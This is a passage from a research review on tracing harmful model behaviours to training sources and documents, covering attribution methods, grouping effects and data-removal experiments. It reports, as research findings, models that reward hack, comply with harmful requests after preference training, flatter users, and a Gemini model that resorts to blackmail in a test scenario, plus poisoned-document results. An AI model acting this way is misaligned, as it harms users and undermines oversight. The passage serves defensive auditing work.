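Removing either source from the full mixture lowers the rate by 4 points. The interaction is

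rate with both − rate with A only − rate with B only + rate with neither

The first three terms come to 12 − 8 − 8 = −4, so everything depends on the missing run.

| Rate with neither source | Interaction | Reduction from removing both |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −3 points | 11 points |
| 4% | 0 | 8 points |
| 8% | +4 points | 4 points |

In the top row, the sources are partly redundant, so removing both reduces the rate by more than the sum of the two separate reductions. In the bottom row, removing the second source after the first has no further effect. If the developers need a rate below 2%, removing both sources is enough only in the top row, but the results of removing one source at a time are identical in all three rows.

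The reward-hacking results give approximate values for a table of this kind. The rate of misaligned answers was 4.3% for the untrained model, 6.7% after training on reward hacking alone, 5.4% after training on ordinary answers alone and 15.7% after training on the mixture. The interaction is 15.7 − 6.7 − 5.4 + 4.3 = 7.9 points, more than two-thirds of the total rise of 11.4. The values are approximate because Clarke and colleagues kept the total number of examples fixed, so the mixture contained fewer of each kind. Still, an auditor comparing the mixture with reward hacking alone would give the ordinary answers a score of +9 points, although nothing is wrong with their content.

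An interaction also depends on the scale of measurement. *CONCORD-Rec* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, notes this when it applies the same formula to parts of a model. In the middle row above, A adds 4 percentage points with or without B, but in relative terms it doubles the rate without B and raises it by only half with B. The auditor should choose the scale before seeing the results, and percentage points are the natural choice if the developers have set a limit on harmful answers.

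Random variation between training runs makes interactions between sources hard to measure. If the rate of harmful outputs varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points, an interaction estimated from one run per combination has a standard error of 4 points, because the estimate combines the errors of four runs. Twelve runs per combination, or 48 in all, would reduce the standard error to about 1.2 points. Testing every pair of sources is also rarely feasible. A corpus with 24 sources has 276 pairs, and each pair needs at least one run with both sources removed.

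Auditors therefore have to decide which pairs to test. Clarke and colleagues' results are a reason to start with pairs of sources that contain the same kind of request and response but differ in a recognisable feature, such as a template. The researchers suggest that developers could standardise such features before mixing sources, but they haven't tested whether this prevents the effect.

### Evidence that an effect is stable

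The effect of many sources may change little from one reasonable mixture to another. Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A helps B while B hurts A*, fine-tuned models on 94 mixtures of task types, such as definitions and multiple-choice questions, and tested them on types left out of training. For two models trained on the same collection of papers, a formula that gave each type one fixed effect explained 77% and 75% of the variation in accuracy across unseen mixtures. Adding a term for every pair of types raised these figures to 84% and 85%. On a second, smaller collection, the fixed effects explained 56%, and adding the pair terms lowered this to 52%, perhaps because there was too little data to estimate them.

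The effects were similar in models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters but agreed much less between the two collections. Siboni and Rostami also recorded predictions for new mixtures before training on them. Their predictions were off by 2.3 percentage points on average, compared with 6.2 for a prediction of no change. These results concern accuracy rather than harm, and an average effect could hide a behaviour that appears only with a particular cue.

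There is also some evidence that the effect of harmful data is stable. After Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their image models on entirely safe images, the models originally trained on larger shares of unsafe images still produced more of them, though the gap between the cleanest and most contaminated models narrowed from 9.8 points to 6.9. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work by Souly and colleagues in which a fixed number of poisoned documents had the same effect regardless of the amount of clean text in the training data.

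"Stable" means different things in these two cases. If developers double a corpus without adding to a harmful source, the source's share falls by half. Its effect should shrink if it depends on that share, as in the image models, and stay the same if it depends on the number of documents in the source. An auditor who claims that a source's effect is stable has to specify whether the share or the number of documents stays constant.

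To support the claim that a source can be judged apart from the rest of the training data, an auditor could remove it from several mixtures that contain different proportions of it and different other sources, including those most similar to it. The effect on harmful outputs should have the same sign and about the same size each time, allowing for variation between repeated runs. The auditor should measure the effect after all the later training that the released model will receive, using prompts with and without the features that mark the source. Checking a new mixture against a prediction recorded before the run would be a stronger test than fitting the results of completed runs. If the developers later add a source with the same tasks or format, the auditor would need to repeat the test with that source included.

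## Do the conclusions change when documents are grouped differently?

An auditor who tests a source in several mixtures has already decided what counts as one source. A large web forum could count as one source, or each of its boards could. The auditor could also ignore websites and group documents by genre. This choice can change which group looks most harmful, even though the documents stay the same.

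Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem, meaning that statistics about areas depend on how the map is divided. According to *The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics*, it first drew attention in studies of correlation, including one by Gehlke and Biehl in 1934 and Robinson's in 1950. *Problems of Scale and Zoning*, in the UCGIS GIS&T Body of Knowledge, a geography reference work, says maps can differ in scale or zoning. Two maps differ in scale when the areas on one nest inside the areas on the other, as counties do within states. They differ in zoning when they have the same number of areas but different borders. Robinson's illiteracy figures show a scale effect, since the correlations were stronger across the large census divisions than across states.

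Stan Openshaw and Peter Taylor published the classic demonstration in 1979, using Iowa's 99 counties. The correlation between a county's Republican vote in 1968 and its share of residents over 65 was 0.35. They then merged counties at random into fewer, larger zones, thousands of times, recalculating the correlation each time. When the exercise is repeated with slightly different data, for which the county correlation is 0.22, the result changes with both the number of zones and the placement of their borders. Over 1,000 random maps with 48 zones, the correlation averages 0.29 and ranges from 0.04 to 0.50. With six zones it averages 0.59 and ranges from −0.36 to 0.99, so the choice of borders alone can change the correlation from negative to almost perfectly positive.

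Even a simple average can change when the same population is divided into different areas. Wong (2004), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)*, gives the non-white share of the population of Washington, D.C. as 69% for the whole city, 72% by census tract and 56% by zip code. The last two figures appear to be averages that count every area equally. Weighting each area by its population would give 69% for both tracts and zip codes.

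### Splitting and merging sources

Mixture regression has the same weakness when an auditor centres the coefficients on the average source, because each source then counts equally. In the invented corpus from earlier, the encyclopedia, forum and dialogues alone produce harmful answers 2%, 10% and 50% of the time, and the forum's centred coefficient was −10.7. Suppose the developers list the encyclopedia as six subject collections, each with a rate of 2%. The average across sources falls from 20.7% to 9%, so the forum's coefficient becomes +1 and the forum moves from better than average to worse, although no document has changed.

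Ranking sources by total score also depends on how finely the auditor splits them, because splitting a source divides its total among the parts. A forum whose posts have a total score of 1,000 ranks above a collection of novels with a total of 500. If the auditor treats the forum as ten boards with a total of 100 each, the novels rank first.

The between-source share of the variance in document scores also depends on how finely the sources are divided. Splitting sources never lowers this share, and it reaches 100% when every document is its own source. An auditor who wants to know whether websites or genres explain more of the variation should therefore compare groupings with similar numbers of groups.

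### Sources crossed with genres

In the example below, two sources have 1,000 documents each, divided between two genres, and each cell gives a mean influence score.

| | Forum posts | News items | All documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 0.30 (100 posts) | 0.10 (900 items) | 0.12 |
| Source B | 0.25 (900 posts) | 0.05 (100 items) | 0.23 |
| Both sources | 0.255 | 0.095 | 0.175 |

B's overall mean is nearly twice A's, yet A has the higher mean in each genre. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. It occurs because forum posts score 0.20 higher than news items in both sources and make up 90% of B but only 10% of A. This difference in make-up raises B's mean by 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.16 relative to A's, while B's lower scores within each genre reduce it by 0.05, leaving an overall gap of 0.11.

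If both sources had the same share of forum posts, the overall gap would be a weighted average of the gaps within genres, so no reversal could occur. An auditor can therefore rule out this kind of reversal by checking that the sources have the same mix of genres, even without scores for each genre.

When sources do differ in their mix of genres, separate scores for sources and for genres don't determine how each source scores within a genre, just as the totals in Robinson's census tables don't determine the cells. The totals in the example are 120 for A, 230 for B, 255 for forum posts and 95 for news items. If document scores lie between −1 and 1, A's forum posts could average anything from −0.75 to 1, and B's anything from 0.17 to 0.37, so the auditor would not know which source had the worse forum posts.

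### Which comparison fits which decision

If document scores can be added together and stay the same after retraining, developers who can only drop a whole source should drop B. That would remove 230 of the corpus's total score of 350, while dropping A would remove 120. The comparison within genres is irrelevant to this decision.

Developers who can filter a genre everywhere should compare genres instead. Deleting all forum posts removes 255, slightly more than dropping B, and also means losing 1,000 documents.

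The comparison within genres matters when developers need a certain amount of each genre, perhaps because forum posts teach a model informal conversation. A set of 100 forum posts and 100 news items would have a total score of 40 from A and 30 from B, so B is the better supplier.

Removing a genre can also change the ranking of sources. Once the forum posts are gone, source A still has 900 news items with a total score of 90, while source B has 100 with a total of 5. If the auditor kept using the original ranking, the developers would drop B next and remove 5 instead of 90. The auditor also cannot add up the scores of groups that overlap. Source B scores 230 and the forum posts score 255, but deleting both removes 260 rather than 485, because B's 900 forum posts belong to both groups.

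Adding more categories doesn't settle which source is worse. Suppose A's 100 forum posts include 90 long ones averaging 0.32 and 10 short ones averaging 0.12, while B has 450 long posts averaging 0.35 and 450 short ones averaging 0.15. A's forum posts still average 0.30 and B's 0.25, but B is now worse for both long and short posts. A further division might reverse the order again. The auditor therefore has to choose the groups based on which documents the developers could delete or replace.

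### How documents get their genre

Crawlers record which website a page came from, but someone has to assign its genre. The most detailed public example is WebOrganizer, which Wettig, Lo and colleagues built to describe a web corpus of 200 billion tokens (*Organize the Web*, 2025). They considered websites too fine a division for this. About 18,500 sites had more than 1,000 documents each in the corpus, while 14.7 million had fewer.

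WebOrganizer gives each page one of 24 topics, such as health, and one of 24 formats, such as tutorial. The researchers drafted definitions based on existing web directories, had a large language model label sample pages, and revised the definitions after reading the results. Labelling the whole corpus with the large model would have cost too much, so they trained two small classifiers, with 140 million parameters each, to imitate it. They trained the classifiers first on a million labels from a cheaper model and then on 80,000 from the large one.

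Some category boundaries reflect what the models could distinguish. The large model often had trouble distinguishing discussion forums from comment sections, so the researchers merged the two. They also put cooking recipes under tutorials to avoid very small categories. An auditor who relies on these labels can't compare forums with the comments under news articles, or tell whether recipes contributed to a high score for tutorials.

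Topic and format are almost independent. Their normalised mutual information, which is 0 for unrelated labels and 1 for labels that determine each other, was about 0.10. Wettig and colleagues also used an algorithm to group the documents into 24 clusters by the similarity of their numerical representations. By the same measure, the clusters scored 0.46 against the topics but only 0.13 against the formats. If a harmful behaviour came mainly from one format, an audit that used such clusters could easily miss the connection.

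The same researchers ran what amounts to a test of the zoning effect in language models. For each of the three groupings, they trained 512 small models on different mixtures and used the results to choose a mixture for two benchmarks, MMLU and HellaSwag. They then trained a one-billion-parameter model on each chosen mixture. The table gives accuracy on HellaSwag (a test of common sense) and ARC-Easy (a set of easy science questions), and average accuracy over nine benchmarks.

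| Grouping used to reweight the corpus | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 62.2% | 51.6% |
| 24 clusters | 59.4% | 66.1% | 53.2% |
| 24 topics | 56.2% | 70.3% | 53.7% |
| 24 formats | 60.9% | 65.8% | 53.4% |
| Topics and formats combined | 60.1% | 69.7% | 54.6% |

The three groupings have similar averages but differ much more on individual benchmarks. Reweighting by topic lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, one of the two target benchmarks, while reweighting by format raised it by more than three points. A developer who had tried only topics might have concluded that changing the mixture couldn't help with HellaSwag. Small differences in the table may be noise, and the experiment tested skills rather than harm.

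Wettig and colleagues combined topics and formats by multiplying the two sets of proportions instead of testing all 576 pairs. This assumes that the best share for a format is the same in every topic. The method worked well in their study, but an audit that made the same assumption could miss a harmful combination, such as health advice on forums, if most other health text and forum posts were harmless.

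They also measured how much of a document filter's benefit comes from the genres it favours. The FineWeb-Edu filter scores web pages for educational value, and developers keep the highest-scoring ones. Copying only the mixture of topics and formats in those pages achieved up to 84% of the filter's improvement, so genre was nearly as useful a unit as the document for that filter. Copying the mixture chosen by another filter, DCLM-fasttext, worked considerably less well, apparently because that filter depends more on differences between pages of the same genre.

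An auditor who already has document scores can regroup them with almost no extra computation. In *GRASP*, Min, Chen and Li (2026) scored web documents for their effect on a science benchmark and averaged the scores by WebOrganizer topic and format. Articles had positive averages, while notices, support pages and FAQs had negative ones. Regrouping leave-group-out scores takes far more computation, because it requires 24 retrainings for the topics, another 24 for the formats and up to 576 for the topic-format pairs. Min and colleagues warn that attribution scores are approximations and not definitive evidence that a single document caused a behaviour, so a regrouped average can be no more reliable than the scores used to calculate it.

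### What labelling errors do to group scores

Random labelling errors make groups look more alike, and they distort rare groups most. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 forum posts with a mean score of 0.30 and 9,000 other documents with a mean score of 0.05, and a classifier mislabels 5% of each. It will label 950 forum posts correctly but will also label 450 other documents as forum posts, so nearly a third of the documents in the forum group don't belong there. The group's mean score is then (950 × 0.30 + 450 × 0.05)/1,400, or about 0.22 instead of 0.30.

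Classification errors can distort the comparison more when they correlate with the scores. Suppose 20 of source A's 100 forum posts score 0.90 and the other 80 average 0.15, which gives the same mean of 0.30 as before. If the classifier labels those 20 as news, perhaps because they imitate news reports, the mean for A's documents labelled as forum posts falls to 0.15. A's forum posts then seem milder than B's, although the classifier mislabelled only 2% of A's documents.

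Leave-group-out effects can be even more sensitive. Fine-tuning on a random 5% of the bad career advice described earlier misaligned a model about as much as fine-tuning on all of it. If a classifier missed 5% of such advice and developers deleted the rest, the harm might barely change, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the genre was harmless. The missed text might do less damage in a large corpus, where other text can dilute it.

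### Removing groups of images by unlearning

Murata and colleagues tested the effect of mislabelled groups with GUDA, their method for estimating leave-group-out effects in image generators. They used diffusion models, which learn to produce images by removing noise step by step. They start from the finished model instead of retraining without the group. They add noise to the group's images and train the model to turn them into similar images from the remaining data instead of the originals. A second term in the loss keeps the model's predictions for the remaining images close to what they were. The group's score for a generated image is the resulting drop in a lower bound on the image's log-probability.

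GUDA's scores can be checked by retraining the model without each class of training data in turn. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten equal classes, GUDA and retraining identified the same class as having the largest effect for 72.7% of 2,048 generated images, compared with 10% by chance. GUDA took about two hours, and retraining took 208. Averaging the gradient scores of individual images did nearly as well, at 71.6%, but took 35 hours. GUDA's full ranking of the classes was much less reliable, with a rank correlation of only 0.27 with retraining. In a harder test with 16 artistic styles, GUDA and retraining identified the same top style for 45.6% of images.

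Murata and colleagues then moved 5% of the images in each CIFAR-10 class into other classes at random. Agreement on the top class fell from 72.7% to 67.3%, and the methods based on image similarity and on averaged gradient scores lost similar amounts. But they retrained the comparison models on the same mislabelled groups, so the experiment measures how well GUDA predicts the effect of removing a slightly mixed group, not how much that effect differs from the effect of removing the true class.

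This is encouraging evidence that unlearning can identify the most important group, but it doesn't show how accurate the approach would be for text. Genres vary widely in size, and a classifier's mistakes are unlikely to be random. The version of GUDA for CIFAR-10 also finds similar images by comparing pixels, which has no direct equivalent for documents. GUDA requires groups that don't overlap, so an auditor could apply it to topics or to formats, but to use both at once they would have to treat each combination of topic and format as a group. Isonuma and Titov's unlearning method works on language models, but it would need its own test with mislabelled groups.

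### Real sources and divisions made afterwards

*Traceprop* offers some evidence on whether groups need a real origin. The method saves a compressed gradient for each training example, along with the file and row it came from. The tests of source scores used tabular data in which each source supplied certain columns. Traceprop combines the size of a prediction's gradient for those columns with the influence of the source's training examples, while the baseline uses only the size of the gradient. The table shows how precisely each method picked the top source.

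| Data | Traceprop | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (criminal records) | 63.0% | 46.6% |
| Home Credit (loan applications) | 56.7% | 52.4% |
| Lending Club (completed loans) | 67.0% | 61.9% |
| Bank Marketing (a bank's sales campaign) | 48.1% | 50.3% |

The first three datasets combine records from several real upstream sources. Bank Marketing is the single table mentioned earlier, which researchers divided afterwards. Its small deficit was not statistically significant after correction for testing four datasets. The gain on Home Credit seems to fall short of the five-point margin set in advance, although *Traceprop* counts it as a pass.

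One failure in four datasets doesn't show that divisions made afterwards are uninformative, because Bank Marketing differs from the other datasets in more than where its groups came from. The tables also differ from a text corpus in that one row can contain columns from several sources, whereas a document normally comes from one. Researchers also created topic and format labels afterwards, and reweighting by those labels still improved language models' average performance in experiments by Wettig and colleagues.

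## When has removing sources or documents reduced harmful outputs?

However the data is grouped, the decisive test is to change it, retrain the model and measure the harm again. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri did this for both documents and sources in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

### Preference data in OLMo 2

Xiao and Aranguri studied OLMo 2 7B, a language model whose developer, the research institute Ai2, publishes its training data and intermediate versions. Ai2 fine-tuned the model on example responses, then trained it on about 378,000 preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt, an accepted response and a rejected one, and the training makes the accepted response more likely relative to the rejected one.

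After preference training, the model began to comply with harmful requests it had previously refused, as long as they came with an instruction about form. For example, it always refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but it complied 95% of the time when the request added "no more than 50 words". Before this training, it refused both versions every time. Nobody had planted this behaviour, so there was no list of responsible documents to check against.

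The researchers looked for the responsible pairs with a probe, a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to a behaviour. They generated 8,000 harmful requests and kept the 150 for which only the preference-trained model gave a harmful answer, and only when the instruction about form was present. Let a(x) be the internal activity of the earlier model, averaged over the tokens of a response x. For each request, they subtracted a(refusal) from a(harmful answer), and the average of the 150 differences is the probe, v. The score of a training pair is then

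cos(a(accepted response) − a(rejected response), v)

A high score means the accepted response differs from the rejected one in the same way that harmful answers differ from refusals. The score doesn't estimate how training on the pair would change the model.

In the same dataset, the accepted response in the five highest-scoring pairs fulfilled a crude or explicit request and the rejected one refused, while in the five lowest-scoring pairs the accepted response was the refusal. Deleting every pair with a prompt of this kind would therefore remove examples that teach the model to refuse as well as those that teach it to comply. Not all of the low-scoring pairs are good data either. In one, the accepted response declines to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme.

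Xiao and Aranguri changed the data in three ways, repeated the preference training after each change, and tested the models on 120 harmful requests that included instructions about the form of the answer.

| Change to the preference data | Pairs changed | Fall in harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the highest-scoring pairs | 30,000 (8%) | 63% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected responses in those pairs | 30,000 (8%) | 78% |
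| Delete every pair with a response from any of four models | Perhaps 139,000 (37%) | 84% |

The first two changes made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests, and swapping also slightly lowered its maths test score. Deleting 30,000 pairs reduced the harm less when a toxicity judge or the gradient method LESS chose them than when the probe did, although both alternatives reduced it more than the probe for the smallest deletion.

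The last row treats the model that wrote a response as its source. Twenty models wrote the responses, and Xiao and Aranguri removed every pair in which any of the four worst models had written the accepted or the rejected response. The post doesn't give the number of pairs removed. If the 20 models had supplied equal numbers of responses, the deletion would have removed about 37% of pairs (1 − 16/20 × 15/19), more than four times as many as the deletion based on the probe. The real number could be very different, because some models may have supplied far more responses than others.

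The 84% is therefore weak evidence that the source is the better unit. On this estimate, deleting by source removed about 0.6% of the original harm per 1,000 pairs, compared with 2.1% when deleting by score. This comparison favors deleting by score, since the highest-scoring pairs should do the most damage and later deletions should achieve less. A proper test would delete the 139,000 highest-scoring pairs, but the researchers stopped at 30,000. The 84% may also be slightly too high. Ranking the pairs in four ways produced four different sets of models, and the figure appears to come from the set that worked best.

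The researchers also used document scores to choose sources. For each model, they calculated what share of its accepted responses appeared in the 3,000 highest-scoring pairs. This was a sensible way to combine document scores by source, because in an average, pairs that teach refusal could have cancelled out pairs that teach compliance.

Removing whole sources may have worked because of how Ai2 made the dataset. Several models answered each prompt, GPT-4o graded the answers, and the highest-graded answer became the accepted response. A model that readily complies with harmful requests would produce similar answers to many prompts, including some that the probe ranks too low to delete. But a compliant answer becomes the accepted response only if GPT-4o grades it above the alternatives, so the grading may be partly responsible.

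Ai2 (2026) reports that preference training also made the next generation, OLMo 3, more compliant with harmful requests, and that Goodfire traced part of the increase to individual pairs. Many of the requests used a fictional setting as an excuse. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* found that correcting the learning signal from these roughly 260,000 pairs prevented the loss of refusals while keeping a similar gain in general performance. The same methods only partly reduced two other faults, invented web links and flattery of users who asked nonsensical questions about physics.

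### A mixture with a known cause

Rosser and Lee (2026) tested four ways of scoring fine-tuning documents. Their positive control was a mixture in which they knew the cause of the harm. It contained 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which produce emergent misalignment, and 6,000 ordinary conversations. They deleted the 6,000 highest-scoring examples and retrained the model.

| Method for choosing the 6,000 deletions | Share of financial examples deleted (recall) | Misaligned answers |
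|---|---|---|
| No deletion | – | 18.72% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Shift in internal activity | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0.00% |
| Source label | 100.0% | 0.00% |

The judge read each document and scored it for the behaviour. The probe classified the model's internal activity and was trained on synthetic responses that strongly showed the behaviour or its opposite. The remaining activity-based method compared the change fine-tuning made to the model's internal activity on a document with the change it made on the test questions.

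Removing examples by source label worked as well as the best document-level method and required no scoring. This is expected when every example in one source is harmful and none in the other is.

Recall only roughly predicted how much a deletion would reduce misalignment. The method based on shifts in activity found fewer of the financial examples than EK-FAC did, but deleting what it found left half as much misalignment. It may have found the more damaging examples, or the difference may come from variation between training runs. The judge missed 163 financial examples, yet the retrained model gave no misaligned answers, probably because the 5,837 ordinary conversations left in the mixture diluted the effect of those examples.

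### Behaviours that survived filtering

Rosser and Lee then applied the same four methods to behaviours that no one had planted. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 documents from its own fine-tuning data and chose seven behaviours that became more common:

- using bold type and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks
- leaning liberal
- siding with the Chinese government
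- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

In most cases, deleting a method's top 10% or 25% of documents for a behaviour and retraining reduced that behaviour no more than deleting the same number of documents at random. Refusal was the clear exception. A probe also seemed to work for ethical frameworks, but that training run had barely turned the model into an assistant, so its other behaviours had disappeared too.

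After the 10% deletion, the model told users that their feelings were valid as often as before. This is especially surprising because only about 0.2% of the documents contained "valid" along with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", so the deletion could have removed all of them. The judge was instructed to ignore a document's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference, which may have contributed to its failure, but the other methods had no such instructions and also failed.

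Rosser and Lee also fine-tuned one version of the model on coding problems alone and another on reasoning and science problems alone. Both versions developed every behaviour except refusal, although they used bold type and validated feelings less often than the model trained on the full mixture. If coding problems are enough to produce a behaviour, deleting the documents that visibly display it is unlikely to remove it.

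The results for refusal differed in this experiment too. When the researchers supplemented the coding problems with the 25% of documents that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal, the model started refusing. Since deleting documents of this kind had also weakened refusal, this is good evidence that they caused it.

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for the other behaviours. Fine-tuning may teach them through faint cues spread over nearly all the documents, or the model may have learned them earlier, as part of an assistant character that almost any fine-tuning data brings out. They favour the second explanation for OLMo 3, because Ai2 had already trained it on 100 billion tokens rich in maths, code, instructions and worked reasoning. Before fine-tuning, the model rarely gave a usable answer. When they counted only the usable ones, it was closer to the fine-tuned model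 on every behaviour, and on some the difference disappeared.

Earlier learning can't be the whole explanation. A sizeable difference remained for refusal, bold type and the validation of feelings, and another test suggested that fine-tuning had taught the model to refuse and to validate feelings. Yet filtering affected only refusal. The researchers also repeated the deletions for two behaviours, starting from a version of OLMo 3 that had not yet been trained on the 100 billion tokens. Filtering then worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings, but still less well than they had expected.

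The experiment used only 25,000 documents, about 1% of the full fine-tuning set, and the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters. The resulting model gave usable answers 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the version Ai2 released. Earlier training may influence a weak assistant's behaviour more than a fully trained one's. Most of the seven behaviours also aren't harmful, and filtering changed only refusal, the most safety-relevant one.

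Some readers also questioned how broadly the result applied, and one of the researchers agreed that it has no bearing on filtering pretraining data. The finding about bold type is the most disputed. Rosser and Lee removed the bold markers from the training documents, and the share of answers containing bold type did not fall. One reader attempted a quick replication with an AI model and reported that removing the markers did reduce bold type when they were removed from more than the coding data. The reader also found bold type in 69% of answers before fine-tuning, compared with 29% in the original experiment. The reader warned that the replication could contain subtle errors, so the question remains open.

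### Replacing a source's responses

Changing responses can work where deleting them fails, as Luo and colleagues found when they rewrote training examples. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (2026) reports a similar result for two traits of the company's Gemini 3 Flash model, which often doubted that the year was 2026 and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

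Developers often fine-tune a model on responses written by another model, called the teacher. The researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on different teachers' responses to 10,000 prompts from OLMo's fine-tuning data. Both traits persisted when the teacher was Gemini 3.1 Pro. They largely disappeared when the responses came from OLMo's original data or from either of two other companies' models. The prompts were the same each time, so the responses must have caused the difference.

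The researchers then looked for the prompts that mattered most. For 734 prompts, at least one of the two sets of responses mentioned a date, and for 540, at least one involved role play. Replacing Gemini's responses to the date prompts with OLMo's, while keeping Gemini's everywhere else, eliminated the confusion about dates. Doing the same for the role-play prompts eliminated the blackmail. But removing either set of prompts had almost no effect.

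One plausible reason is that the other Gemini responses contain milder forms of the same behaviour, and deletion leaves no counterexamples to them. Replacement adds counterexamples in the most relevant situations. The researchers are unsure whether the behaviour spreads from these milder examples or from a more general Gemini character. In either case, an auditor who relied on leave-group-out effects would have scored the date prompts near zero, although changing the responses to them was enough to remove the trait. Similarly, in the OLMo 2 results, swapping the responses in 30,000 pairs reduced the harm more than deleting the pairs did.

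The teacher is not always the right unit, even for the same model. Gemini 3 Flash also expresses distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong. Changing the prompts weakened this trait, but changing the teacher made little difference. An OLMo model fine-tuned on the same data showed less of the trait, so some of it may come from pretraining. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* attributes most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits to the combination of pretraining and fine-tuning, not to later stages such as reinforcement learning.

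### Removing a category of text before pretraining

Filtering before pretraining avoids the problem of earlier learning, because the model has not yet learned anything. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) tested this on a corpus of about 100 million words, small enough to train a model in about 30 GPU-hours. Classifiers labelled 3.39% of the sentences toxic or hateful. The researchers trained one model after removing these sentences, one after removing an equal number of non-toxic sentences instead, and one after a language model had rewritten the toxic sentences.

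Removing the toxic sentences clearly reduced the model's preference for stereotypes and slightly lowered its language performance. Removing the non-toxic sentences lowered performance by about as much but did not reduce bias as much. The bias therefore fell because of the content of the deleted sentences rather than the smaller corpus. Rewriting had a surprisingly small effect on bias. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the rewriting model introduced its own biases. A politely reworded sentence can also keep the original's stereotype.

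Removing sentences by category label worked in this well-controlled experiment, where the researchers measured how often a model preferred a stereotypical sentence to its opposite. They did not measure toxic output, and the model fills in missing words and can't hold a conversation, so the experiment doesn't show whether removing the same sentences would make a chatbot less abusive.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, worked at a much larger scale and filtered by subject instead of tone. They wanted to prevent models from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon, and used a public test of related but harmless knowledge as a proxy for that dangerous knowledge. Their strictest filter deleted every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, which removed 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of those used in the final stage of training.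 They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, the same number as for an unfiltered model.

When the filtered models had to judge each possible answer on the test separately, they did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The filtered models also resisted relearning the material during 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, whereas a few hundred steps of further training can usually undo safeguards added after pretraining. The main comparison was with an unfiltered model, not with a model trained after random documents were removed. But randomly removing one document in twelve would hardly erase knowledge of one area of biology and leave everything else intact.

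Choosing documents by keyword is crude, and these keywords must have caught many harmless papers, but that did little damage here. *Deep Ignorance*, a summary of the work by EleutherAI, which helped produce it, concludes that developers should usually worry more about filtering too little than too much. Filtering too much would do more harm in preference data, where neighbouring pairs can train the model towards the opposite behaviour.

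Filtering has limits even when the goal is to remove knowledge. The filtered models could still answer questions when the researchers put the relevant passage in the prompt, so a model with a search tool could recover much of what the filter removed. Adding deliberately false versions of the biology papers to the training data did not improve on filtering and often raised the models' test scores.

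O'Brien and colleagues also doubt that filtering works equally well for attitudes. They cite two studies, including the 4chan experiment described earlier, in which models pretrained without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training. They suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, while a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or comply with a harmful request. This would explain why removing the biology papers was so effective, but it is a hypothesis. The OLMo 2 experiment, however, shows that filtering can reduce at least one harmful tendency when the responsible pairs are easy to identify.

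### What success depended on

Removing or replacing a whole source worked in two situations. In the financial mixture, the source was uniformly harmful, so its label identified the documents to delete. In the Gemini experiments, the teacher's way of answering caused the fault, even though few of its responses looked faulty. In such cases, a source label can identify documents that no content filter would flag. However, developers lose the source's harmless documents unless they can obtain replacements from another source.

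Document scores worked when a minority of the documents was responsible for the behaviour and the scores could separate them from the rest. This was true of the refusal examples in OLMo 3, the compliant pairs in OLMo 2 and, with keywords instead of scores, the biology papers. Removing the documents that display a behaviour doesn't work if the remaining documents can still teach it, which was probably the case for the validation of feelings. When only a few words in a document cause the harm, as in the passages that IF-Guide targeted, even an accurate document score leads developers to delete too much.

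Removing sources and removing documents both failed when the behaviour was spread across the data or when the model had learned it before fine-tuning. In both cases, random removal does about as well as targeted removal. If the model learned the behaviour before fine-tuning, the audit has to cover the earlier training data, because scoring the fine-tuning documents can't make up for leaving it out. If the behaviour is spread across the fine-tuning data, developers would have to change the responses throughout, for example by generating them with a different teacher model.

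## How should an auditor choose a unit before changing the data?

Retraining took Rosser and Lee more time and money than all their scoring methods, so an auditor should decide what to score, and at what level, before anyone deletes data. Matlin and colleagues recommend matching the unit of attribution to the unit of intervention. If developers can only keep or drop a whole website, the auditor should estimate the effect of dropping it. If they can filter its pages, the auditor needs scores for pages, and if they can mask passages during training, the auditor needs scores for passages.

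The type of change an attribution method estimates also has to match the change the auditor plans to make. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calculated exact effects for a small image classifier, which ruled out approximation error. Removing an example and giving it more weight still produced different rankings of the training examples, and changing the measure of behaviour also changed the rankings. Two attribution methods can therefore disagree because they estimate different quantities, even if neither makes a mistake.

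Murata and colleagues found a mismatch between single images and whole styles in their test with 16 artistic styles. One method unlearned a single generated image and ranked the styles by the resulting changes in loss. The ranking did little better than chance at predicting the effect of removing a whole style.

### What each kind of evidence leaves open

Matlin and colleagues also separate five questions that an audit might try to answer. The table paraphrases their list.

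| Question | Relevant evidence | What the evidence doesn't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Which data contributed? | Influence scores for a stated behaviour and a stated change to the data | That the same data will matter in a later training decision |
| What might explain the contribution? | Reading the documents and comparing rival explanations | That the model depends on the pattern a reader notices |
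| Does the explanation predict new results? | Predictions tested on evidence that played no part in making them | That predicting influence scores amounts to predicting the effect of changing the data |
| Does changing the data help? | A controlled comparison that also measures other behaviours | That the reason for the change was right, or that the change would work elsewhere |
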